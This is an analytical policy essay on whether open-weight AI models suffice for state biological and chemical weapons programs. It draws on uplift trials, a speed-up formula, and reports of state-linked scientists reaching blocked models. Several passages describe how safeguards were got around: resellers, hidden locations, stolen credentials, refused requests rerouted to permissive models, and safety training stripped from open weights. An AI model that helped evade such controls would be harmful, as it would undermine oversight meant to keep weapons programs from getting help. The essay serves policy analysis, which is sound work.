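# Whether open-weight AI models behind the frontier are enough to help state weapons programs

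## What does it mean for an open-weight model to suffice?

Several governments ran secret programs to develop biological or chemical weapons in the twentieth century, and governments still accuse one another of running them. Scientists in most fields now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the literature, analyse data, write code and plan experiments, and the trained scientists in weapons programs have the same reasons to want it. The most capable AI models run only on servers that their developers or licensed hosts control, but anyone can download models somewhat behind them for free. How much would a weapons program lose if it could use only the downloadable models?

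The answer affects decisions that governments have begun to make. Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of them, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. That is a major disruption, and how much it hinders a foreign weapons program depends on what the program could do with models that don't require such a licence.

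The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its parties from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or the means to deliver them as weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires its parties to destroy any they have. Under both treaties, whether work is lawful depends largely on its purpose, so the same experiment may be lawful in one institute and unlawful in another.

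### Open-weight, closed and frontier models

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until they hold what the model has learned. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes this from "open source", which strictly also requires the training data and the full code. Someone who has only the weights cannot rebuild the model from scratch. That matters little to a weapons program, which wants to use the model and perhaps alter it, because the weights are enough for both.

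Users can access a closed model only through servers run by its developer or a licensed host. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, and the current ones are closed. Open-weight models follow them after a lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and the first open-weight model reaching it. The lag differs from the score gap, which is the difference in test scores between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same date. If progress is slow, a narrow score gap can go with a long lag. It is generally agreed that open-weight models still trail the frontier. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, even Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, says its model trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it claims to beat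 some closed models at particular tasks.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected data to improve it for a particular use. A drug company, for example, might fine-tune a general model on its laboratory records. If the company has the weights, it can do this on its own machines without sharing the records with anyone.

A request to a closed model goes to a server, where software can inspect, refuse and record it. The developer can later close the account or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded model, which runs on the user's own machines, needs no internet connection and sends nothing back. The developer can't recall the model because the weights are a file, and deleting the original leaves every copy in place. Licence terms are a weak substitute for these controls. Özcan and colleagues mention that Meta's open-weight models allegedly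 served Chinese military purposes although the licence expressly prohibited this.

Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the weights too, and anyone who has the weights can change them. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research organisation, reports that her team could remove the safeguards of several open-weight models cheaply and easily. For a state with its own AI engineers, such refusals are therefore only a nuisance, and the model's capability is what matters.

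### State programs and lone novices

Most people who test AI models for biological danger have focused on novices rather than state programs. Their concern is that a model might turn a novice, working alone or in a small group, into something like an expert. They measure uplift, which is how much better or faster people do a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities that compared novices who had several frontier models with novices who had only internet search. Those with models were about four times as accurate on questions of biosecurity knowledge. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a laboratory trial by the non-profit Active Site, in which 153 people with minimal experience in biology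 attempted tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of those with only the internet. Evidently, knowing an answer doesn't guarantee being able to carry it out in a laboratory. Neither trial tested people who do such work for a living.

The companies' safety policies have much the same focus. Zhang collected the phrases that twelve AI developers use to describe the people who might misuse a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Amazon writes of "a non-subject matter expert", Google DeepMind of "low to medium resourced actors", and OpenAI of novices and terrorists. Some policies also cover more capable actors, such as Anthropic's, which includes "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". But the word "state" appears only once in these phrases, in OpenAI's "non-state actors". The closest exception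 is a statement outside the policies. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might assist "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction.

Open-weight models fare worse than closed ones in this respect. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators designed their methods largely for closed models. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026 and found that only one family's evaluation satisfied the practices they propose, while most satisfied none of them.

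Unlike novices, scientists in a state program know their field. They gain little from an explanation of the basics and more from a model that can take over part of an expert's work, and they have a better chance of noticing when it is wrong. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who conducted oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programs, observes in *Bio hazards* that a user who needs a model's help will not know when it gives bad advice. Expertise reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The same article reports Anthropic's finding that PhD-level experts using its models worked much more quickly and wrote better protocols for complex virological experiments than those with only the internet, but every protocol still contained a critical error.

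A program with laboratories can discover such errors by experiment, though this takes time. It has money for computers and for engineers to run them. It may also hold records of its own past work, including the failures that scientists seldom publish, and it can fine-tune an open-weight model on them. Tacit knowledge, the skill that people and teams gain by practice and find hard to write down, is another advantage. States vary in how much of this they have. A mature program works now, a dormant one worked once and lapsed, and a nascent one is only starting and may lack some of the skills that separate a state from an amateur.

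A state weapons program needs secrecy more than most users do, because it has to hide what it is doing from foreign governments and often from its own staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons organisation, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Requests to a closed model pass through a company's servers, possibly in a hostile country, and Anthropic says that what it sees there gives it insight into threats that even governments lack. A program may accept a weaker model for the sake of privacy, so test scores measure only part of an open-weight model's value to it.

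### Some help, most of the help, or success

An open-weight model could "suffice" for a state weapons program in at least three senses. The weakest is that the model gives some help. Hardly anyone would deny this, since a tool that summarises papers and writes analysis code saves any scientist some time, including one who works on weapons. At the other extreme, the model makes the program succeed, so that a state that has it ends up with a working weapon. That is a very strong claim, and it depends as much on money, organisation and political will as on AI.

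A claim between these is that an open-weight model gives most of the help that a frontier model would. A government deciding whether to withhold a frontier model needs to know whether this claim is true, because withholding the model takes away only the help that the open-weight model doesn't already give. Whether the weapons program succeeds is a separate question, since an open-weight model may give most of the available help to a program that fails anyway, or only a little of it to one that succeeds.

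Zhang uses a related concept, marginal risk, for the degree to which a model increases risk beyond what is possible with the tools already available. Marginal risk therefore depends on which tools one counts as available. The novice trials compare a model with an internet search. For a state that can download and run an open-weight model, the frontier model should instead be compared with the best open-weight one.

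### The open share

Suppose that a program needs T0 months to reach some fixed goal without AI, To months with the best open-weight model and Tf months with a frontier model. The frontier model saves it T0 − Tf months; the open-weight model saves it T0 − To. The open share is the part of the time a frontier model would save that an open-weight model also saves:

open share = (T0 − To) / (T0 − Tf)

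The share is 1 if the open-weight model saves as much time as the frontier model, and 0 if it saves none. "Most of the help" means a share well above one half. A government that denies the program the frontier model holds it at To months where it might have needed only Tf, so To − Tf is the most that denial can delay it. Rearranging the terms gives

To − Tf = (1 − open share) × (T0 − Tf)

A low open share thus doesn't guarantee that denial would delay the program much, because even a frontier model might save it only a few weeks. If the frontier model would save years, denial can still cause a worthwhile delay despite a high open share. Any estimate of the delay therefore needs a figure for how much of the program's work AI can speed up at all.

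The actual delay may be shorter than To − Tf, because the program might reach the frontier model through intermediaries or steal it. Open-weight models also improve while the program is under way, which shortens To. A state with enough chips may also train its own model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret for its armed forces and security services, though he was thinking of drones and surveillance rather than biology.

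A real program runs once, with whatever tools it has, so even its director could observe only one of the three times. Any figure for the open share is therefore an estimate, and the formula is mainly useful for getting people who disagree to specify where. Counting months also misses some things that a state would care about, such as doing the same work with fewer people, which would make the program easier to hide.

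The formula's worst omission is tasks that only a frontier model can do. It assumes that the program eventually reaches the same goal in every case. If the goal depends on a problem that the program's scientists cannot solve alone or with an open-weight model, To has no finite value, and denial blocks that route until open-weight models catch up or someone finds another method. Such tasks might require harder reasoning or more agency, meaning the ability to carry out a long task with tools and little human direction. A program could have a high open share on nine-tenths of its work and still be stuck on the rest.

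### Three answers in dispute

One answer is that open-weight models already give a state most of the help, so the open share is close to 1. Guerra nearly takes this view. Her team at RAND found the capabilities of the open-weight models it tested "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and she says that model safeguards alone will not slow a sophisticated state with a bioweapons program. She also calls such tests snapshots, which is fair, because two models may give comparable answers to test questions but save an expert team very different amounts of time over a year of work.

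A rival view holds that the frontier's advantage is decisive for experts in particular, because they do not need what weaker models offer but have great use for what only the best models can do. Anthropic's report on misuse leans toward this view. It describes a researcher in a region Anthropic does not serve who spent weeks planning avian influenza experiments with Claude. The company's filters confined this work to its weakest models, and Anthropic estimates that the researcher got substantially less help than a more capable model would have given. This estimate is one company's judgement of its own products, and the weaker models were Anthropic's older closed ones, not the best open-weight models of the day. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, goes further in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build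 biological weapons*, where he speaks of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" drawing on leading models. Anthropic itself says it does not assert that the scientists intended harm.

A third view is that neither kind of model matters much, because the main obstacles are building, testing, procurement and waiting. AI-addressable work is the rest of a program's work, which AI can speed up. If that part is small, T0 − Tf is small, and the open share hardly matters. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, leans this way in the Hindustan Times article, saying that unleashing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. The article adds that nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to work out why an experiment failed, though it also reports that AI models are helping with this. Guerra, too, describes a long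 pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. This is consistent with her other position, since an open-weight model may give most of the help a frontier model gives even if that help is small. The Active Site trial supports the third view for novices, but it is weaker evidence about states, whose scientists may already have the bench skills the participants lacked. By contrast, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that current models already raise the danger, and calls for benchmarks that test how well a model can guide a user through the key elements of success.

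Few of these sources directly address whether open-weight models suffice for states, and much of the related writing is about other actors. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make bioweapons. It estimates perhaps 100,000 expected deaths a year, with great uncertainty, and still finds the benefits of release larger. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* is about terrorism. Amodei discusses states, but as builders of their own powerful models, and he treats the misuse of models for biological attacks as a separate and secondary worry. Neither category clearly covers a state laboratory that downloads someone else's model.

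## How much of a weapons program can AI speed up at all?

A weapons program is a long research and engineering project, and only part of it is desk work. Its scientists read papers, plan experiments, analyse data and write software. They also work at the bench, test what they have made and try to produce it reliably in quantity, while managers hire staff, buy equipment and keep the program hidden. A language model produces text and code, so it can do some of the desk work itself, but it can help with the rest only by advising the people who do it.

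### What AI can and cannot take over

Much of the public evidence on how much AI helps experts comes from system cards, the reports in which AI companies describe their tests of a new model. For its June 2026 card on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic asked specialists in biological defence to try a version of the model without safeguards. They said it made expert research faster and broader, and they especially praised its command of the literature. In the September card for its successor, Mythos 5.1, testers called the model a very reliable partner for literature reviews. It almost never invents a citation, but it sometimes misreports what a real paper found, and only a reader who knows the field is likely to notice.

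Models also do well at analysing data and writing the software for it. Since 2018 Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, has given a test to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. They receive RNA sequences with measured scores, and must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score higher. Mythos 5 beat the 90th-percentile human score at prediction, and Anthropic concludes that it matches the best people in that market. Tests with a clear score, like this one, suit current models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, examined Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic and found it below expert level on the tasks that needed the most judgement and open-ended reasoning.

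Planning research takes a lot of this kind of judgement. Anthropic's testers found that both models offered optimistic plans, revised them only when challenged, and overlooked how errors build up over a long project. Mythos 5.1 also produced plans that ignored stated limits on staff and laboratory space.

A model can suggest why a lab experiment failed, but somebody still has to repeat it, and the cells take just as long to grow. Testing and production depend even more on equipment, materials and waiting. The chemical plans that Anthropic's testers drew up with Mythos 5 looked plausible on paper but faced problems of scale that the model could not solve.

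AI can help with only some of the work of organising a program. Testers rated Mythos 5.1 very strong at logistics, and a manager can use any good model to draft a schedule. But no model can get a government to keep funding a failing project, or departments to share what they have learned when secrecy rules forbid it.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

The best argument that neither frontier nor open-weight AI matters much to a weapons program starts from tacit knowledge. A written protocol leaves out much of what an experienced scientist does, partly because the scientist does it without noticing. Newcomers learn it by working beside people who already know it. Some of it is specific to one team and its equipment, so another expert group may fail to repeat the team's results from the published account. Language models learn mostly from text, so if nobody wrote the crucial knowledge down,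 it could not have been in any model's training text, and a frontier model has no advantage here over an open-weight one.

Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected the oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programs, is one of the scholars who stress such obstacles. Secrecy makes them worse. Most researchers at the Soviet Biopreparat didn't know the purpose of their work, and people in that position can't easily tell colleagues which of their skills matter for it. On this view, a program can have money, trained staff and all the relevant papers and still make no progress for years.

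Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments wrongly treat weapons work as dependent on tacit knowledge, or skills that nobody can put into words. They point to people without formal expertise who completed complex technical projects. They also say the usual tests overlook what AI adds for people who are already skilled. Experts still disagree about tacit knowledge, and Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* gives this disagreement as one reason why it is hard to infer real danger from a model's test results.

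Brent and McKelvey's reply rebuts part of the argument. Some skills are unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write them down, and a model that can discuss a failed experiment at length may convey many of these. But a model saves little time on skills that take practice however well they are explained.

The argument is also weaker for a mature program, whose scientists already have the skills in question. They may instead lack time for reading, analysis and planning, which AI saves them.

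### Trials with people

If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, AI should help people much more with written tasks than with laboratory work. The randomised Active Site trial, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), tested laboratory work. On its main measure, completion of the core tasks, there were four successes with AI and five without, which was not a significant difference. With so few successes, however, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect on that measure. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI improved success about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI either modestly reducing success or doubling it, so the trial does not prove that AI doesn't help in the laboratory.

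*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial, in which ten novices tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. AI seemed to help somewhat, but ten people are too few to tell a real effect of that size from chance.

Results from planning exercises are less consistent than the tacit knowledge argument would predict. In a two-day trial that Anthropic describes, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, against 25% for people with only the internet, though all of them made critical errors. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights asked non-experts to plan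 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had a model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers could confirm a material improvement only for the radiological plans.

None of these trials establishes how much AI would help state scientists. Gupta and colleagues excluded people of medium and high skill, and the biology part was open to people who had started a degree in the subject but not to those who had finished one. Both laboratory trials also used novices, and the models in Hong and colleagues' trial date from mid-2025 and are well behind today's. None of the trials used an open-weight model as the baseline.

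Experts have less to learn from a model than novices do but can make better use of it, and one early comparison suggests they gain more. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) tested 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students on written tasks. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now long out of date. Nobody seems to have published a trial of how much AI helps experienced scientists with lab work, although such a trial would bear most directly on state programs.

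### What Anthropic concludes about experts

Without such a trial, the closest substitute is the developers' judgements, and Anthropic has published the most detailed. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced actors in producing novel chemical or biological weapons. It can't have been very sure, since that same month it said it could not confidently rule out some help to moderately resourced state programs.

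By June, Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos 5, and had changed its view. It said that without safeguards the model can significantly help well-resourced threat actors. It thought the model "can likely accelerate well-resourced expert teams" working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It still judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

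These positions are compatible because of how Anthropic defines the threshold. A model crosses it by replacing the scarce experts who are now the main barrier, letting a well-resourced team do the whole job without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. A model that saved an expert team a great deal of time would still fall short if the team needed its experts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this definition is narrower than the previous one and leaves out other ways a model could help. The objection is a good one for states, because a state that already employs experts mainly wants them to work faster.

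The strongest evidence of expert-level help came from a benign exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant-disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with a specialist in using AI. The pairs had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the pairs with general microbiologists beat all three pairs with plant-disease specialists. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average, but no pair worked without AI to test that estimate.

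However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that its testers considered new, and that it would carry out a plan even after detecting flaws in it. Anthropic also could not check in a laboratory whether any of the model's biological designs would work.

Later system cards have not changed the conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a model no more capable overall than Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with safeguards, and Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. In September it reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.1. The biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. When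 Anthropic repeated the rice exercise with five biologists, the specialists came out slightly ahead, which suggests that the ranking of so few teams means little.

Anthropic has commercial reasons both to play down its models' dangers and to advertise their capabilities, and it is hard to say which is stronger. According to the September card, users who know how to challenge the model's recommendations catch its errors more often, while other users carry the errors forward. Trained scientists in a state program are therefore likely to get more out of the same model than the novices tested in most trials.

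### The limit on the overall speed-up

AI can save an expert many hours without bringing the end of the program much closer. Suppose that a program would take T0 months without AI and that A of those months are AI-addressable work. If a model makes that part s times as fast, it takes A/s months, while everything else takes as long as before. The total is

T = (T0 − A) + A/s

T cannot fall below T0 − A, however large s becomes. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster processor helps when it handles only part of a job.

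In a hypothetical 60-month program, 24 months are AI-addressable and the other 36 are spent on building, laboratory work, testing, procurement and waiting. An open-weight model that makes the addressable part 1.5 times as fast cuts it from 24 months to 16, so the program takes 52. A frontier model that doubles the speed cuts it to 12, so the program takes 48. The open-weight model saves 8 months and the frontier model saves 12, so the open share is 8/12, or about 67%. Denying the program the frontier model delays it by at most 4 months. Even a model that did the addressable work instantly would leave 36 months, making the whole program only 1.67 times as fast.

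If both models speed up the same part of the work, the open share depends only on the two speeds. Writing so for the open-weight model's speed-up and sf for the frontier model's, A cancels out:

open share = (1 − 1/so) / (1 − 1/sf)

The table changes one assumption at a time, except where both models improve together. All the figures are invented.

| Case | AI-addressable months | Speed-up, open / frontier | Total months, open / frontier | Open share | Cost of denial |
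|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 24 | 1.5 / 2 | 52 / 48 | 67% | 4 months |
| AI can speed up less of the work | 12 | 1.5 / 2 | 56 / 54 | 67% | 2 months |
| AI can speed up more of the work | 48 | 1.5 / 2 | 44 / 36 | 67% | 8 months |
| Open-weight model barely helps experts | 24 | 1.1 / 2 | 57.8 / 48 | 18% | 9.8 months |
| Frontier model is much faster | 24 | 1.5 / 4 | 52 / 42 | 44% | 10 months |
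| Both models are much faster | 24 | 3 / 6 | 44 / 40 | 80% | 4 months |
| Frontier model speeds up more kinds of work | 24 open, 36 frontier | 1.5 / 2 | 52 / 42 | 44% | 10 months |

How much of the work AI can help with affects the number of months at stake, but the open share stays at 67%. So even if the tacit knowledge argument is right, it changes only the number of months.

The share is much more sensitive to what experts gain from each model. If they learn little from the open-weight model, the share falls to 18% and denial delays the program by almost ten months. But if the frontier model's speed-up is always twice the open-weight model's, its advantage shrinks as both improve. The advantage is four months with speed-ups of 3 and 6, but only 1.2 months with speed-ups of 10 and 20, because both models have by then removed most of the work that AI can remove. The frontier model can avoid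 this decline only if it can do kinds of work that the open-weight model can't, as in the last row.

The rice exercise shows how a large speed-up on one task can shorten a whole program only slightly. If the graders were right, the pairs did about 72.5 days' work in two days, roughly a 36-fold speed-up. But 72.5 working days is only about three and a half months, so a 60-month program that needed one such plan would finish less than 6% sooner.

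Anthropic has seen something similar in its own work. When it surveyed its technical staff about an earlier model, Mythos Preview, they reported on average that the model made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast. METR, which cites these figures in Anthropic's September card, suspects that the staff overestimated their gains. If they didn't, the formula offers one possible explanation, because making less than two-thirds of the work four times as fast less than doubles the overall speed. Most AI research happens on computers, while a weapons program involves more work that software cannot speed up, so its overall gain is probably smaller.

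The formula assumes that tasks happen one after another. In practice many happen at the same time, and speeding up a task that nobody is waiting for saves no time overall. If builders need a year to finish a laboratory, it won't open any sooner if analysts complete their software in three months instead of nine. To the extent that tasks overlap in this way, the example overstates the value of both models.

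It can also understate their value, because better planning may reduce the number of experiments. Suppose that 12 of the 36 remaining months go to repeating failed work, and that a frontier model's advice prevents a third of the failures. The program then saves another four months without anyone working faster at the bench. If the open-weight model could not give equally good advice, the open share would fall from 67% to 50% and the delay from denial would double to eight months. Bad advice can lengthen the program, because an unnoticed mistake in a plan can force another round of experiments. Anthropic's testers found mistakes of that kind in plans from both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

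## What have state-linked scientists chosen when they could choose?

Without a trial that gives experienced scientists both kinds of model, one can look at which kind they choose on their own. Anyone can download an open-weight model for free and use it in private. A scientist who instead works to get access to a closed model that its developer has blocked in their country presumably expects more from it. Economists call this inference revealed preference. If it holds here, open-weight models do not give experts everything they want.

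Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which does not offer Claude in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries. Its misuse report, published on 10 September 2026, describes people who got round this restriction between December 2025 and August 2026, including scientists with links to governments or armed forces.

### The biological cases

Five of the cases concern biological research that could also serve a weapons program. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, Anthropic suspected in each case that the researcher had ties to a government or military in a restricted country, or had deliberately hidden their location and identity.

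| Setting of the research | Route to Claude | Help sought or received | What Anthropic says about the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian researchers planning work at a military research institute | A commercial platform that evaded the regional block | A grant application, and later the editing of research documents | Filters blocked the grant requests; no estimate for the editing |
| A researcher in a credible institution outside the US | A private account that hid the user's location | Reading the literature, designing studies, analysing data, choosing experiments, writing up | Mostly clerical, and much less than a more capable model would have given |
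| A state-associated infectious disease laboratory | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour | No estimate; filters did not block it |
| A state-supported research program | An account that evaded the regional block | A scientific database and design software | No estimate; filters let most of it through |
| A national public research program | An account that evaded the regional block | Computational design work and quarterly progress reports | No estimate; filters let most of it through |

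Anthropic estimated the uplift in only one case, the researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with its weakest models. For the others, it says only that the help in such cases ranges from organising documents to real research assistance. The most striking example is the grant application written in an hour, which might take a scientist weeks, though an application only asks for money to do the research.

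Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity that it associates with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the results could serve peaceful or harmful purposes. Because most of these users were doing civilian research, their activity is only indirect evidence about weapons scientists.

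Nobody has shown that any of the five scientists worked for a weapons program. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told The New York Times that the company does not know whether the work planned for the military institute "was meant to be weaponised". Two outside experts who read the report before its release were more worried. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said it supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using advanced AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. Andrew Weber argued that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons, so their researchers must not have these models. Anthropic's cases do not establish that those countries are developing such weapons, though he may be right.

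### From a preference to a difference in value

The cases show that some state-linked scientists want Claude and that other people will work hard to sell it to them. The platform that handled the application for the military institute served dozens of life scientists, many with ties to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026 and helped take down the networks behind it, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic concludes that the scientists "have an explicit interest in using US frontier AI models".

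To get from this to the claim that open-weight models do not suffice, one needs an assumption about costs. Let Vf be what a closed model is worth to a scientist and Cf what it costs to use, counting money, effort, refused requests and the risk of exposure. Let Vo and Co be the same for an open-weight model. The scientist chooses the closed model if Vf − Cf is greater than Vo − Co, or in other words if

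Vf − Vo > Cf − Co

If scientists choose a closed model even though it is harder or riskier to use than an open one, they must find it more useful. At first sight it is harder and riskier, because a scientist in a blocked country has to pay a reseller or hide their location, Claude may refuse the request, and Anthropic may pass what it sees to governments.

But a large open-weight model needs expensive servers and someone to maintain them, whereas a reseller can supply a Claude account immediately. Some resellers use stolen credentials and can sell access at a discount, so a scientist may pay less than the list price for Claude. Many of the scientists on the platform may have had little say in using Claude, since the platform's developer decided which models to offer.

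These points are weaker for scientists who can use an open-weight model without running it themselves. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot offer their models as online services, and a scientist in China can use them without hiding anything. If the scientists in Anthropic's cases had that option, an open-weight model would have been more convenient. Anthropic doesn't name their countries, so we can't tell whether they did.

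Habit and software are also possible explanations. Several of the weapons engineers in Anthropic's report used Claude Code, a tool in which the model writes and tests code in the user's own files. They may have valued the tool as much as the model behind it. But Claude Code does not require a closed model. Anthropic found people who had set it up to work with DeepSeek's models instead of Claude.

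The researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude showed a preference for Claude, but not for a frontier model. Anthropic's filters confined the work to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. When Anthropic retired it, the researcher moved to Claude Haiku 4.5, which is in the company's weakest class. Someone who wanted the most capable model and could not get it from Anthropic would be expected to compare these older models with the best open-weight ones of 2026. Perhaps the researcher did and still preferred Claude, or was used to it, or was also using an open-weight model, which Anthropic would not have seen.

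Only one case of misuse in the report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Either the safeguards on those models kept people away or weaker models were good enough. The grant application drafted in an hour instead suggests a preference for new models, because its author used Claude Opus 5, which was then at most a few weeks old.

Capability probably explains some of the demand. In Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, Klein says that a year earlier the models would not have been as good at improving drone or missile software. Anthropic had not reported such weapons work before but now describes six cases. If engineers had wanted any AI they could get, more of them might have turned up sooner, though Anthropic may also have become better at finding them.

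### How strong a preference, and whose?

Even a genuine preference for the frontier is weak evidence of how large the open share is, because people choose the better of two tools even when the difference is small. Suppose that a frontier model saves a scientist ten hours a week and an open-weight model saves nine, so the open share is 90%. The scientist should still choose the frontier model if getting access to it takes less than one extra hour a week. The same choice would make sense if the open share were 20%. The cases are therefore evidence that the open share is below 100% for some kinds of work, but they don't show how much a government would lose without frontier models.

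These cases are also a biased sample. A provider sees only the requests that reach its own models, so every scientist in the five biological cases had used Claude for at least part of the work. Anthropic can't count the scientists who tried an open-weight model and were satisfied with it. The 35 research efforts could be most of the AI-assisted research at their institutions or a tiny fraction of it.

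This bias is worst for scientists in secret weapons programs, who matter most to this question. No AI company could see a secret program that ran open-weight models on its own machines. If a state had moved all its secret weapons work to such models while its civilian scientists kept using Claude, Anthropic would find a good deal of civilian science, some of it worrying, and no confirmed weapons work. That is roughly what Anthropic did find, but it would also find this if the weapons scientists used no AI at all.

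Still, state bodies are not always careful. Anthropic describes a local Chinese state security bureau that used Claude every day to write briefings on dissidents abroad and produced a manual on how to do it. Two units associated with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies used Claude to build surveillance tools, and one of them gave it the source code of what is probably a government case-management system. If security services expose their operations to an American company, some weapons scientists may do so too. Anthropic's count also misses some people who use closed models, because some reach Claude through partners that keep no record of what users write, and others use closed models from different companies.

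Anthropic has a commercial interest here. It sells the product that foreign scientists reportedly prefer, and it argues that developers should offer advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users, which is impossible once a model's weights are public. It also accuses the makers of several leading open-weight models of illicit distillation, the unauthorised use of Claude's answers to train their own models. But the report includes much that embarrasses Anthropic. By its own account, its bans lasted days, its filters let through most of the work in two of the biological cases, and Claude wrote much of the code that the reseller platform used to avoid Claude's refusals. A company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left these out. The descriptions of what users did therefore deserve more trust than the company's explanation of why they did it.

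### People who use both

Drawing conclusions from which model scientists chose also assumes that they used only one. Some of the users in the report used both Claude and open-weight models, and how they divided the work between them is more informative than the fact that they used Claude.

The platform for life scientists is the only clear biological example. Its developer regarded the researchers as customers who disliked having their requests blocked, and built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Later the developer began sending biological requests to more permissive models, and checked that the ones Claude would reject no longer reached it. Safeguards can therefore make a frontier model the worse choice for the most sensitive questions, however capable it is. The customers could still use Claude for their other work, and it later helped edit documents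 from the research whose grant application it had refused. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the other models were open-weight.

Outside biology, a defence researcher in China used Claude to build software for electronic warfare and for planning attacks on air defences. Anthropic links the researcher's account to institutions including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The software went through 12 versions. The researcher also connected it to a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that the software would eventually have to handle data that could not leave the network. Claude could help write the software without seeing that data.

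In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards. The platform can write an intelligence dossier on the user of any phone number. It runs on local models on the agency's premises, so Anthropic could stop the design work by banning the consultant but could not switch off the platform. Anthropic does not name the local models, but an agency that relied on a consultant and a Claude subscription to build its software almost certainly downloaded them rather than training its own.

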